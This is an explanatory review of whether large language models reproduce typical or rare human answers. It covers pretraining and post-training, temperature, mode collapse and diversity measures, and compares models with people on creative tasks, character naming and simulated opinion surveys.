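# Do Language Models Reproduce Average Human Behaviour or Its Tails?

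## What average and tail mean, and three accounts of what a model reflects

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers build one by training a large neural network on trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and computer code, most of them written by people. Researchers disagree about which of these people a model's answers resemble. Some think a model answers roughly like the average person. Others think it can answer like nearly anyone, including people with rare views or habits. A third view is that the text matters less than the later training, in which developers reward some answers over others.

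The disagreement matters in practice because people already use models as simulated survey respondents, creative writers and brainstorming partners, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. A model that only gave the most common answer would be a poor substitute for a group of people in any of those roles, even if each answer was good.

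### How a base model learns a distribution

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run real text through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to lower a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with only this training is called a base model.

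Suppose a certain phrase occurs many times in the training text, and the next word is "tea" 70% of the time, "coffee" 20% and "water" 10%. A model that put all its probability on "tea" would guess right more often than any other model, but its average penalty would be infinite because it gave zero probability to words that occur. A model with 90%, 5% and 5% would have an average penalty of 0.97. The minimum is 0.80, which a model can reach only by matching the true shares of 70%, 20% and 10%. For this reason, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a measure of coverage: a low value requires the model to give probability to as much of the reference distribution as it can. Pretraining therefore favours a model that gives every continuation its true share of probability, rather than one that predicts only the typical continuation.

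*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models, a family of open base models, with counts of what followed each string in their training text. On a sample balanced by string length and frequency, the probabilities matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of strings. Agreement generally rose with model size and amount of training. But for many other strings the two differed widely, and the models had particular trouble with common strings that have many different continuations. A question on which people disagree is plausibly a context of that kind. Counts also exist only for strings that occur in the training text. Most prompts do not occur there, so the model has to generalise.

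In long texts, a base model can produce too much variety rather than too little. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* cites an earlier finding that models accumulate small mistakes as they write, so their text grows more random the longer it runs.

### What post-training changes

A base model continues text. If a user types a question, it may reply, or it may add four more questions in the style of an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage for one family of models, which makes it a convenient example. The base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then from 100 billion more that the team had chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. Post-training followed in three steps:

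- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training on example answers;
- preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better (here by direct preference optimisation, DPO; the older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF);
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to an equation.

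For the larger model, post-training took about nine days out of 56, but that does not mean its effect is shallow. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model.

They also change what the probabilities mean. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is correct, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% probability are correct. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration after pretraining or SFT, because both use the logarithmic penalty. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but does not rule it out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, and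 notes that later training can make a model less calibrated. Calibration concerns correctness rather than resemblance to people, but the same reasoning applies to resemblance, because a reward objective does not tie the probability of an answer to the share of people who would give it.

### Temperature and conditioning

To produce text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Before each draw, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become about 52%, 28% and 20%. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Some products also cut off the least likely tokens, a method known as top-p sampling.

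Raising the temperature often fails to make a model's answers more varied, because it can add randomness only to a distribution that already has some spread. If a model gives one answer a probability of 99.8% and two others 0.1% each, a temperature of 2 still leaves the first with 94%. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports a real case, in which people and a model gave ratings in response to sentences containing "only" or "even". At a temperature of 1, the model chose the top of the scale in every "only" trial, while people's ratings varied.

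Another way to change a model's output is conditioning, which means changing the text it receives, for instance by describing a speaker. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus asked two OpenAI models for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. A related post-trained model, text-davinci-002, strongly favoured 97. When janus instead had text-davinci-002 continue a Python programming session that was generating random numbers, the model's distribution became fairly flat. On a different prompt, a question about whether bugs are real, setting the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense.

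### Mean, mode and tail

"Average" can refer to the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, or the mode, which is the most common answer. If half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, the mean is 3, so a model that always answered 3 would match the group's mean but none of its members. A model that always answered 5 would match half the members and miss the mean by two points. Stories and jokes have no mean unless they are first converted into numbers, so claims about "average" writing are usually about the mode or typical features.

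The tail consists of answers or behaviours that are rare or extreme in the reference population, meaning the people or texts we compare the model with. In the group of ones and fives, 5 is extreme but not rare, and 3 would be rare without being extreme.

Three properties therefore need to be measured separately: location (where the typical answer lies), spread (how much answers vary) and coverage (whether rare answers appear at all). A model can match people on one and not on another. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) found that raters, on average, preferred models' analogy completions to people's. The most common answer made up 64% of human responses and 85% of the models'. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, nearly all models lost their advantage. The typical answers were therefore about equally good, and much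 of the models' higher average came from giving fewer weak answers than people did.

The comparison here is between many samples from one model and single answers from many people. This is the right comparison for asking whom a model reflects, but it doesn't show that a model is more repetitive than an individual, since one person who answered the same question a hundred times would probably show little spread too.

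### Three ways for a rare answer to be missing

A rare answer may be missing from a model's output for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The model may be unable to produce the answer, may produce it too rarely, or may produce it only when the prompt calls for it.

A model gives every token some probability above zero, so "unable" means a probability so small that no practical number of attempts would find the answer. This can happen when the answer is missing from the training text. If one person in 10,000 gives an answer and the text has 5,000 relevant passages, the chance is about 61% that the answer never appears, and a model that fitted the counts exactly would then give it zero probability. A product that cuts off unlikely tokens can also lose answers that the model could have given.

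*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal measure of how much a model underweights rare answers. It takes an answer drawn from the reference distribution and divides the answer's probability there by its probability under the model. The coverage profile at N is the chance that this ratio is at least N, so lower is better. If people split 70/20/10 across three answers and a model splits 97.9/2/0.1, the second answer is ten times too rare in the model and the third a hundred times. The profile is then 0.30 at N = 10, 0.10 at N = 100 and zero at N = 1,000. A thousand independent draws from the model would still have about a 63% chance of including the third answer at least once.

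The difference between very rare and unreachable answers also affects later training, because a reward can strengthen only answers the model produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. After researchers fine-tuned a model on the correct derivation, reinforcement learning quickly brought it to about 85% exact matches. Without that fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning left the model near 10%.

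The random numbers are an example of the remaining case. Text-davinci-002 seldom gave certain numbers in reply to a plain request, but gave them often when the prompt looked like a Python session. A tester who uses only one prompt cannot tell whether the model can no longer give an answer or just seldom gives it in reply to that prompt.

### Measuring variety

Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. This is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. If 70% of people give one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The inverse, 1/0.54 or about 1.85, is the effective number of answers: how many equally popular answers would produce the same chance of a match. Because one of the three answers is so dominant, there is slightly less variety than in a fair coin toss,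 which has an effective number of 2.

The collision ratio, R, is the model's collision probability divided by that of the reference population. A value above 1 means that the model's answers to one prompt resemble each other more than people's do, which is called mode collapse, and a value below 1 means that they vary more than people's. The table below compares three imaginary models with the same people. Its last column gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

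| Who answers | Shares of the three answers | Collision probability | Effective answers | R | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70/20/10 | 0.54 | 1.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that always gives the first answer | 100/0/0 | 1 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.30 |
| Model that spreads its answers evenly | 33/33/33 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Model that reverses the shares | 10/20/70 | 0.54 | 1.85 | 1 | 0.60 |

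The model in the bottom row has a perfect R, but it is the furthest of the three from the people. The answer it gives most often is the one people give least often. A diversity score alone therefore cannot show whom a model resembles, because it measures only spread.

Exact matching is of little use for longer texts, because two stories with the same plot will almost never share every word. Researchers instead score how similar the texts are on a scale from 0 to 1. Embedding similarity converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The Vendi score uses the similarities between all pairs of texts in a set to calculate the effective number of distinct texts. The choice of measure affects the result. For example, two jokes with the same punchline in different words count as different on a measure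 of wording but similar on a measure of meaning. Skobelev and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the measures they used.

### The choice of reference population

All these comparisons need a reference population more specific than "people". In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT, drew 1,000 responses to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and far from those of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with suitable data, the more a population differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT resembled it (a correlation of −0.70). On some dimensions, GPT was an outlier among all nations. A researcher with an American sample and one with an Ethiopian sample could therefore reach opposite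 conclusions about the same model.

Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, because the people who write it are not a random sample of humanity. They cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, and English is heavily over-represented in language technology. They add that companies' efforts to remove harmful content could move a model further from natural human behaviour, so their results do not show how much each cause contributes.

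Developers also change the text before training a model on it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, and they repeated documents they judged to be of high quality. Both steps are sensible for building a capable model, but they mean that how often something appears in training no longer reflects how often people wrote it.

Text is also an unrepresentative record of what people do, because they write down what seems worth writing down. Novels contain far more murders than ordinary life does, and hardly anyone records an uneventful bus ride. A model could therefore reproduce its training text faithfully and still give a distorted picture of human behaviour. As a small example, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one post-trained model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, picked the name "Avery" 40 times as often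 as expected from the United States population. The census is a fair reference if a user wants a realistic sample of Americans, but not for testing whether the model matches the fiction it learned from.

The same answer can match one reference but not another. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o may answer "7" over 60% of the time when a user asks for a random number between 1 and 10. That fails as a random draw. But people also favour 7, so the model's most common answer matches theirs. We would need to know how often people choose each number to tell whether the spread of its answers matches too.

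### Three accounts of what a model reflects

**The model as an average of its text.** The best-known image for this account comes from a 2023 essay by the writer Ted Chiang, who likened ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG" of the text on the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from an image. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises his argument as saying that a model's output looks new because the model compresses its text instead of storing the exact words. Chiang was writing about compression, not the average person. Lin lists his phrase, alongside the slogan that models are "the average of the internet", among several careful analogies that others later stretched into general theories.

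The account predicts that a model's typical answer lies at the centre of its text, that its answers vary less than people's, and that rare answers stay missing however the prompt is worded. All this should already appear in base models, before any post-training. Taken literally, the account conflicts with the logarithmic penalty, which a model minimises by matching each answer's share of the text, not by collapsing the answers into one. A better version is that a network of limited size, trained on limited text, will probably learn common patterns before rare ones. Lin replies that blandness usually comes from product choices, such as low temperature, cautious training and uniform instructions, and recommends varying the prompt and the settings before blaming the model. That is good advice, though the experiment on "only" shows that answers can be monotonous even at a temperature of 1.

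**The model as a simulator of many people.** In *Simulators* (2022), janus argued that a base model is best understood as a rule for continuing any text, and that the characters in its output are separate from that rule. The essay compares the rule to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an examination, but if the student fails, we conclude only that the student has not mastered the material. Similarly, a wrong or hateful answer belongs to the character that the prompt evoked, and another prompt could evoke a character with the opposite views. A persona, in this sense, is a character with stable traits that a model can write as.

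On this account, a prompt that doesn't specify a speaker should yield answers about as varied as those of the people who write such texts. Describing a speaker should move the centre of the answers towards that speaker's views, and the right description should elicit even rare views. The essay also argues that a model can portray people and situations that never occurred in its training text, because it has learned general patterns as well as examples. This argument is about models that learn by prediction alone. The essay acknowledges that a page of text leaves most of what produced it unknown, so the model must guess at the speaker. If there is little text about a group, or outsiders wrote it, the simulation may be a caricature.

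**The model as a product of what training rewarded.** This account grew out of early reports of mode collapse. Besides the random numbers, janus found that text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time when asked whether bugs are real, and often ended with the same sentence even after janus changed the text partway through. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also reports an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, about a model that the company had trained too hard to produce positive sentiment, which steered whatever it was writing towards a wedding party.

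The original essay blamed RLHF, but janus published a correction after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 by that method. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in this model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in RLHF models. It also reported that some RLHF models were more varied than base models. These findings undid the attribution to one method, but not the broader idea that post-training narrows output. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later short statement of the problem, blames both RLHF and instruction-tuning, and suggests that the loss persists because users see the better single answer but not the missing variety.

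If this account is right, a base model and its post-trained version should answer the same question differently, and the location should move towards the answers that training rewarded, even if few people give them. Spread should shrink where training consistently rewarded one kind of answer. Coverage could rise or fall, since rewarding correct solutions might make a rare one common. The account's weakness is that "training rewarded it" can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can test it only if they say in advance what the reward favoured, or compare versions of one model whose training differed in a known way.

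The accounts could all be correct, because they may describe different stages. The persona selection model, a later proposal, combines two of them into one account in which post-training selects one of the many characters that a base model can simulate. To distinguish the accounts, a study would ideally ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions, with and without a description of the speaker, and compare both sets of answers with those of one fixed reference population.

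## Open-ended and creative tasks

A request for a slogan, a story or a horse's name has many good answers rather than a single correct one. A model can respond differently each time without losing accuracy, so these tasks are a good test of how widely its answers vary. Computer scientists mostly give a model the same prompt many times and measure how similar the answers are. Psychologists mostly give models creativity tests designed for people and compare the models' scores with people's.

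### How often one model repeats itself

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took requests from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They selected 37,426 short English requests and used GPT-4o to pick out those with more than one valid answer, which left 26,070. About 58% of these are for creative content and 15% for brainstorming.

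The main experiment used 100 of the queries, all of which people had checked were open-ended. The team tested more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens. For each model and query, the team embedded the 50 answers and averaged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. The average exceeded 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases.

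For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers at random from the whole pool, and those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most random pairs answer different queries, so part of the gap comes from the difference in topic. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an advertisement for a phone case. The team warns that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. A matched baseline, and therefore a collision ratio, would require people's own answers to the same 100 queries, but the study collected people's ratings of answers instead.

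One query asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When the team plotted the embeddings of all 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map, the answers formed two clusters, a larger one centred on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver". A flat map discards most of the detail in an embedding, so the answers within a cluster may differ more than they appear to. Still, English has plenty of other metaphors for time, such as money, a thief or a healer.

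Min-p sampling helped only a little. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, which keeps text readable at high temperatures. At a temperature of 2, it reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

### Comparison with human writers

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did collect human answers for *NoveltyBench*. They count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. They used this rule instead of raw embedding similarity, which can treat a paraphrase as a new idea or miss a real difference. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, trained a small model on 1,000 of them and used it to sort the rest of the data. On the remaining 100 pairs, it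 agreed with the human labels 79% of the time (an appendix gives 71%), so small differences between the language models tested are unreliable.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, and the team sampled ten answers to each from 20 models at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Small models varied more. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the smallest model gave 5.7 and the largest 3.0. The most varied model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, gave 6.7. But much of that variety was of little use. On a second measure, which also scores the quality of each new answer, this model got 2.8 out of 10, less than GPT-4o's 3.3.

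Eight people answered 100 of the prompts. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. The five GPT-4o replies shown in the paper were three spellings of Silver Mist, plus Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Asked for the best car of 2023, the people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies shown.

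A third prompt was to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize. Maryam Mirzakhani was the most common answer, or mode, for both people and GPT-4o, but only two of the eight people gave it, compared with four of the five printed GPT-4o replies. One of the 28 pairs of human answers matched, compared with six of the 10 pairs of GPT-4o answers, so the collision ratio is about 17. This figure is rough because the answers were few and were chosen as illustrations.

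The eight writers were the paper's authors. Zhang and colleagues treat the variety in their responses as a lower bound for people in general, because all eight work or study at one university. However, they also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have made their responses more varied.

The same study tested three ways of getting more variety from three of the models. Rewording the prompt and telling the model to give each user a novel answer both made little difference. When the researchers instead kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the eight people in variety. The models could therefore produce the missing answers, but seldom did in response to a plain request. Spread was low, but coverage was much better than the first ten answers suggested.

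### Character names in fiction

Names are convenient for measuring repetition because a program can count exact matches. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde generated 44,782 stories with 20 models, in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given items, shown as pictograms or listed in words.

When models were given no special instructions, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. A model choosing evenly among 14 names would produce about the same rate. A model's most frequent name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages.

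These names are much rarer among births than in the stories. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the birth register, but it made up 16.6% of the generated characters and 0.7% of births. None of the most frequent names in the English stories was among the 100 most popular in American records. Compared with birth records, a model's typical answer lies in the tail. Fiction would be a fairer reference, as with "Avery" earlier, but the study has no human stories written from the same pictograms, so it cannot show how far the models' choices differ from novelists'.

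This repetition is hard to fix. Telling a model to avoid clichéd names did not reduce it. Banning the model's 20 most frequent names cut matches to about 1.6%, but other names took their place, with one Gemma model naming 44 characters Hemlock. The ban also lowered the share of English names that appear in the American register from 52% to 20%. The best method cut matches to 0.4%. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names, while a separate program kept a running count and rejected names that had become common. Most of the reduction came from making the model list several candidates with probabilities, which is called verbalized sampling.

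This study also has some of the most recent evidence, with models that include GPT-5.4 Nano (a match rate of 3.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (18.8%). Most of the 20 models are small or inexpensive, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. But there is little sign that newer models' ability to reason before answering will help. In the four model families that the team could test with reasoning on and off, name repetition stayed the same or rose slightly when reasoning was on.

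### Where models fall in the range of human scores

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), people list uses for a common object. For example, building a house is a typical use for a brick, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*). Human raters or a trained program score each use for originality.

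In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program finds an embedding for each word and calculates the similarity of every pair. The score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity). "Rosemary" and "prickle" are less similar than "shoes" and "soccer", so they give a higher score. Zhuo and colleagues report an average score of 80.9 (an average similarity of about 0.19) among 26,585 people from 159 countries, with a standard deviation of 6.6.

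*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), using 500 word lists from each model. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Gemini Pro about the same as people, and the other models in the main comparison lower. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the human average, but none matched the average of the top-scoring half of people.

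In a bell-shaped distribution, the average of the top half of people lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still fall short of it. The comparison with the top half therefore does not show that half of all people beat every model. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores.

Other comparisons disagree about whether models outperform the average person, but mostly agree that the best people outperform models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed the research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, while the best people stayed ahead. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) reports on a DAT study that tested 10,000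 people on four continents, according to the HKU Bulletin (2026). The study's preprint, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential*, found that models were no more creative than people on average and that people were ahead in the upper tail.

Three smaller studies looked more closely at the tails:

- Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, tested 14 models. All of them beat the average person on the AUT, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top 10% of human answers. If models had the same distribution as people, the figure would be about 10%.
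- Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, gave the AUT to GPT-4o and 81 psychology students. The model's scores clustered around the students' average, with neither the weakest nor the strongest results.
- Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, had models write chains of associated words. Leading models matched ordinary American adults, and professional actors did better than both. People's scores ran from 0.35 to 0.85, and the models' from 0.69 to 0.83.

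The absence of low scores among model answers matters as much as the absence of high ones. A human average includes people who were tired, bored or rushing to get paid, and Domanti and colleagues suggest motivation as one reason why GPT-4o beat the less creative students. A model that never gives a careless answer has an advantage over the human average even if none of its ideas are better than people's.

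Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, and found that larger models scored higher on the DAT, but that the gains shrank as size increased. They found the same pattern when models wrote plot summaries for films. Newer versions are not always better. GPT-4-turbo, for example, did clearly worse on the DAT than its predecessor, GPT-4.

### A test that random words can win

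The DAT measures only the distance between words, so a list can score well without making sense. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) scored 500 lists of nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database. No model family outscored these random lists at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when told the name of the test and asked for the highest possible score than when given the usual instructions. The researchers conclude that the DAT is not a valid measure of creativity in models.

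Part of the problem is that GloVe, the standard set of embeddings, tends to place rare words too far from all other words, which inflates the score of anyone who lists obscure nouns. Nakajima and colleagues used a newer kind of embedding that is less sensitive to rarity. The two kinds gave similar but not identical results, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues offer a partial answer. Every model they tested scored higher when given the DAT's instructions than when simply asked for ten words, so the models were following the instructions rather than listing words blindly. This shows that a model can do the task, but not that the task measures the same thing in models as in people. In people, DAT scores correlate with scores on other creativity tests, but a random list has no other abilities for its score to correlate with. When the same team had models write haiku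 and film synopses, the human texts scored clearly higher than even GPT-4's on a related measure of how widely a text ranges in meaning.

Nakajima and colleagues propose a stricter version of the test, in which the ten words must also relate to a cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random words fail because they are unrelated to the cue. Smaller model families often did best, while more advanced ones gave words that were closer to the cue and less varied.

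The critique undermines claims that a model is more or less creative than some percentage of people, but it does not affect simple counts of which words come up, where models and people differ most.

### How good answers can add up to few ideas

In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant". More than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists contained "ocean". The most common word in people's lists was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of them. Two random GPT-4 lists would therefore both contain "microscope" about half the time, whereas two random people's lists would both contain "car" in about one pair in 5,000.

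The DAT does not measure this repetition, because it compares words only within each list, not across lists. A model that gave the same excellent list 1,000 times would get the same high score each time.

Suppose, as an invented example of the AUT, that 1,000 people each suggest one use for a brick, and judges score the suggestions out of 10. Six hundred people give 20 ordinary uses between them, each scoring 3. Another 350 give 100 better uses, each scoring 6. The last 50 each give a different use, scoring 9. The group averages 4.35 and produces 170 ideas. Now suppose a model answers the same question 1,000 times and always gives one of the same five uses, each scoring 7. The model averages 7, and each of its answers scores higher than those of 95% of the people. But it produces only five ideas, and none scores as high as the 50 best human ideas.

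Real models are less uniform than this one. Haase and colleagues found that the same model, given the same prompt, produced answers that ranged from below average to original. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, its lists repeated fewer words and scored higher, so more variety did not lower quality for this model and task.

GPT-4's usual answer, "microscope", also counts against the idea that models give the average person's answer. It must be rare among people, because no word appeared in more than 1.4% of their lists. Elara is likewise a usual model answer but rare in the birth register. In both cases, the model's most common answer lies in the tail of the human distribution, and the model repeats it far more often than people repeat their own most common answer. The task explains part of this, since the DAT asks for unusual combinations, but people had the same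 instructions and did not converge on a word.

### Whether different models give different answers

If each company's model repeated its own set of ideas, users could recover some variety by switching between models. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) tests this by comparing different models with each other instead of comparing each model with itself. Their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), compares seven models from seven developers with 102 people. Besides the AUT and the DAT, it uses Forward Flow, in which each person starts from a given word and writes up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before.

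The table below gives the originality and variability results for each test. Originality describes individual answers. Variability is the average distance between different people's answers, or different models' answers, to the same prompt, so a variability of 0 would mean identical answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
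| Alternative Uses Task | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people, slightly ahead on two tests and behind on the third, but their answers were much more similar to one another on all three. The originality result depends on which people took part. These participants, recruited online, averaged 75.3 on the DAT's usual scale, while the models scored 80.1. That score would have been just below the average of the much larger sample that Zhuo and colleagues used.

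Wenger and Kenett also tested whether the models' answers were similar only in form. Their first AUT prompt produced longer answers from models than from people, so they reworded it until the lengths were similar. They then compared only one-word uses. Variability rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap. Form may explain much of the original difference, but not all of it. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised their variability on the full test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

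Using models from different developers seemed to add very little variety. Five versions of Meta's Llama varied about as much among themselves (0.441) as unrelated models did (0.445). The comparison is small, though, and could easily have missed a modest difference.

Jiang and colleagues found similar overlap on everyday requests. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

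The models still differed from one another. For each query, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models they came from. The average was about eight, compared with one if all 50 had come from a single model and about 22 if the 25 models had been indistinguishable. Character names were also partly shared and partly specific to a model. Elara and Elias recur across models, but Tiber, the most frequent name in one Gemma model's English stories, was not generally popular.

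Two further studies differ on how similar models' answers are. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to steer models away from obvious solutions. Some of the prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still produced similar ideas, which relied heavily on digital technology. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) asked 24 models and 24 students to invent words and metaphors, and found only minor differences between the two groups in how unique the answers were. The students were all studying English at university as a foreign language, which may have limited their range. Inventing a word also leaves more room for chance than naming a use for a brick. The similarity of models' answers may therefore depend on the task, but nobody has tested enough kinds of task to say how much.

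It is also unclear why models from competing companies give similar responses. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data sources or have been trained on text written by other models, but companies do not publish enough information to check this. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that researchers traced one open model's recurring combination of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

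### One model and many people

Most of these studies compare many answers from one model with single answers from many people, but one person asked repeatedly would probably vary little too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this objection and add that a user who wants a car recommendation may even prefer a consistent model. Wenger and Kenett largely avoid the objection by comparing each model only with other models and each person only with other people. However, seven models trained on overlapping text are less independent than seven people.

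The right comparison depends on how people use the model. For one user with one question, the quality of a single answer matters most. But a popular model answers millions of users who would otherwise have asked different people or thought of something themselves, so the variety of its answers matters too. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Wenger and Kenett cite, writers who had help from GPT-4 wrote more creative stories than writers working alone, but their stories were also more similar to one another.

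## Simulated answers to opinion surveys

Unlike most of the creative tasks, opinion surveys collect many people's answers to the same question, chosen from a fixed list. Researchers can therefore compare a model's whole distribution of answers with the real one. Surveys are also expensive, which gives people a financial reason to simulate them. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people already use models to test questionnaires, to fill in groups that a sample missed and sometimes to replace a survey altogether.

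### Three ways to get a distribution from one model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Americans would answer "How much do you trust vaccines?", an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025). The options are "a lot", "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all". There are three common ways to get a distribution from a model:

- asking for one answer at a time, usually after describing a respondent, then repeating this many times and counting the answers;
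- reading the model's answer probabilities, which means stopping the prompt just before the answer, looking up the probability of each option's letter and rescaling these to sum to one;
- asking the model to state the percentage of a group that would choose each option, such as 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%.

The first two methods should agree if the prompt is the same, the temperature is 1 and the model replies with a single letter, because repeated draws reproduce the probabilities. They can differ if the temperature changes or the model reasons before answering. Stating percentages is a different task. A model can write "20%" with near certainty, as it would any other fact. To show the same 20% in single answers, it would have to choose "somewhat" in one run out of five, although nothing in any one run indicates that it should give that answer.

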